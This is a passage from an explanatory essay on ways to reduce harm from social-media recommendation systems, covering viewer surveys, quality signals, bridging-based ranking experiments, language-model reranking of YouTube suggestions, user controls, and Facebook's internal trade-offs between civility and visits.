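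Videos that broke Meta's rules fell by only 0.34%. This is unsurprising, because a video can match a viewer's interests and still be harmful. A man who follows forty young gymnasts might truthfully give a video of another girl five out of five, and the survey would not record any harm to her because only viewers answer it.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one shown. The recommendation system raises a video's score if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, lowers it if the chance is below 38%, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. In a 14-day test on a large social platform, visits per user rose by only 0.03%, but reported content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6%.

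Viewers' answers about how likely they were to come back improved predictions of who would return the next day, from 78% accuracy to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth their time didn't improve the predictions. A company that cares mainly about return visits therefore has a reason to ask about coming back instead. But a compulsive viewer might also answer "very likely", and neither the question nor a two-week test can distinguish compulsive viewers from contented ones.

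Survey results also depend on the question asked and the answers offered. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Most also choose four or five on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered several degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding". In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

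Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms can also look for an innocuous survey question that happens to justify a controversial change. Publishing the question's exact wording and how much it affects the ranking would make this easier to spot.

### Quality signals

A quality signal scores a post regardless of who sees it. Staff may rate posts, or software may detect clickbait or websites that hardly anyone visits except through Facebook. These signals often conflict with predicted engagement at first, but they may help a platform keep its users.

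Cunningham and colleagues describe two live experiments in which the early effect on usage later reversed. Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks. By three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. Judging either change by a two-week test would have led the company to the wrong choice, even for its own business.

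Going back to a chronological feed isn't a simple fix, because it removes the quality signals that help ranking filter out some posts from untrustworthy sources. When Facebook and Instagram tried largely chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from such sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

Deciding which sources are trustworthy raises questions about speech. According to a New York Times report quoted by Media Matters, a media watchdog, Facebook kept a secret quality score for news publishers, and Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give it more weight after the 2020 US election. CNN and NPR became much more visible, while partisan pages on both the right and the left became less so. Facebook had no neutral option, because ranking by engagement also favours some publishers over others. But publishers can't challenge mistakes in a secret score, and the company could promote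 its friends in the same way.

### Content approved across divides

"Bridging" means favouring content that people on opposing sides approve of. A post with 100 likes from one party and a post with 50 likes from each of two parties have the same raw engagement, but a bridging score would rank the second post higher. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments with politically mixed audiences were generally better, with less bullying and more helpful language. X uses a similar idea to choose which user-written corrections to display.

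Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested bridging and related ideas on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

- The first raised posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
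- The second did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.
- The fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- The fifth added news from an approved list of 95 outlets with varied politics.

Averaged over the five alternatives, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because participants felt cooler towards their own side. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence didn't detectably change. The change in the gap was smaller than the 2.1 degrees by which people's feelings towards the other party warmed when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts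 far down their feeds on X.

Of the five alternatives, only the one that also lowered insults and the one that added news had a statistically significant effect on polarisation by themselves. The one closest to pure bridging, which showed posts that both parties should value, didn't. The polarisation result could be a fluke, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and it only just passed the usual threshold for significance. But the point estimates for all five alternatives went in the same direction, which makes a fluke less likely.

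Daily active time fell slightly on Facebook (by 0.37 minutes, or about 22 seconds) and Reddit (by 0.2 minutes), but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. A feed can apparently be both less divisive and more engaging than the one X's own ranking produces. But participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, especially those who saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller. The experiment also couldn't show how politicians and other creators would respond if an entire platform changed its ranking. They might write more constructively, or they might learn to write attacks that include words the software counts as compassion.

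Agreement between two sides also doesn't protect people who belong to neither. A joke about a small religious minority could amuse Democrats and Republicans equally, and a bridging score based on their approval would promote it.

### Two proposals without live trials

Ghasemian and colleagues added constraints in plain language. They gave language models a person's recent YouTube history and the 30 videos YouTube had recommended next, and asked the models to reorder the recommendations. In one set of instructions, they asked only for a good match. In the other, they also asked for a range of topics and political views, and for conspiratorial or extreme videos to be ranked lower. They concentrated on right-leaning viewing histories because they had few left-leaning histories that included such videos.

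They measured how often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above another video, where 0.50 would be chance:

| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's order | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Match the user's history | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Match the history, with constraints | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

A few sentences of instructions therefore made a large difference, and so did the choice of model. The constraints removed most of the models' gain in relevance, but the lists were still about as relevant as YouTube's or slightly more so. However, YouTube doesn't optimise for similarity to a person's history, and nobody watched the new lists, so the experiment can't show how much engagement a platform would lose. A language model also labelled the videos, with the false alarms described earlier, so some of the videos that moved down were probably legitimate.

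*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching content to the average opinion of the people around a user instead of the user's own. A setting, d, controls how many steps through the social network the software includes. With d = 0 it includes only the user, and with d = 1 it adds those who influence the user directly.

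In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, d = 0 produced distinct camps around the creators. With d = 3 the camps largely dissolved while satisfaction stayed high, and with d = 6 satisfaction fell much further. The researchers also used the real friendship links of 4,039 Facebook users but invented the opinions. They defined satisfaction as closeness between a user's opinion and a creator's, so the simulation can't show whether people would enjoy the feed. The method also depends on a person's network being more varied than the person. If a teenager's friends all follow accounts that promote self-starvation, their average opinion would be no safer than the teenager's own.

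### User controls and coordinated users

Controls let people correct the software directly, for example by muting a word or asking for less of a topic, but few people use them. Default settings have far more effect. According to a Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default. Protective settings should therefore be on by default, and adults should be able to turn them off.

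Users rarely click the small "X" that dismisses a post, but those clicks can help other users. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on them to predict what people would dislike. The new ranking reduced inflammatory viral content by 8–10% and increased the number of posts that counted as worth people's time in surveys by 3.3%.

When clicks affect everyone's feed, people have a reason to coordinate them. Groups report or block opponents to make their posts rank lower, so some platforms limit the influence of each user's reports or give more weight to users with a reliable record. Of 100 people surveyed in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

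Some of this manipulation is benign. Readers on TikTok have organised to promote books by marginalised authors whom they believe the software suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with reading histories from the book site Goodreads. In the simulation, when mainstream readers added niche books to their shelves, the recommender became much better at serving the readers who wanted those books and lost little accuracy overall. A platform that discards all coordinated clicks would block these campaigns along with the malicious ones.

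### When a company won't pay

A remedy can work in a test and still not reach users. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes conflict inside Facebook over such changes. One team trained software to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and ranked those posts lower. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary quoted in the article, the results were good except for the drop in visits, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits.

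The long-term experiments at Facebook and YouTube give companies a commercial reason to accept less engagement in the short term, since clickbait eventually drives people away. But a user who can't stop watching doesn't leave, and neither does a man who enjoys suggestions of young gymnasts' accounts. A company that prevents those harms may never recover the engagement it gives up, so a regulator or court may have to set the limit. If Facebook had been bound by a limit on objectionable posts before its experiment, it could not have launched the weaker version without meeting that limit, however many visits the version saved.
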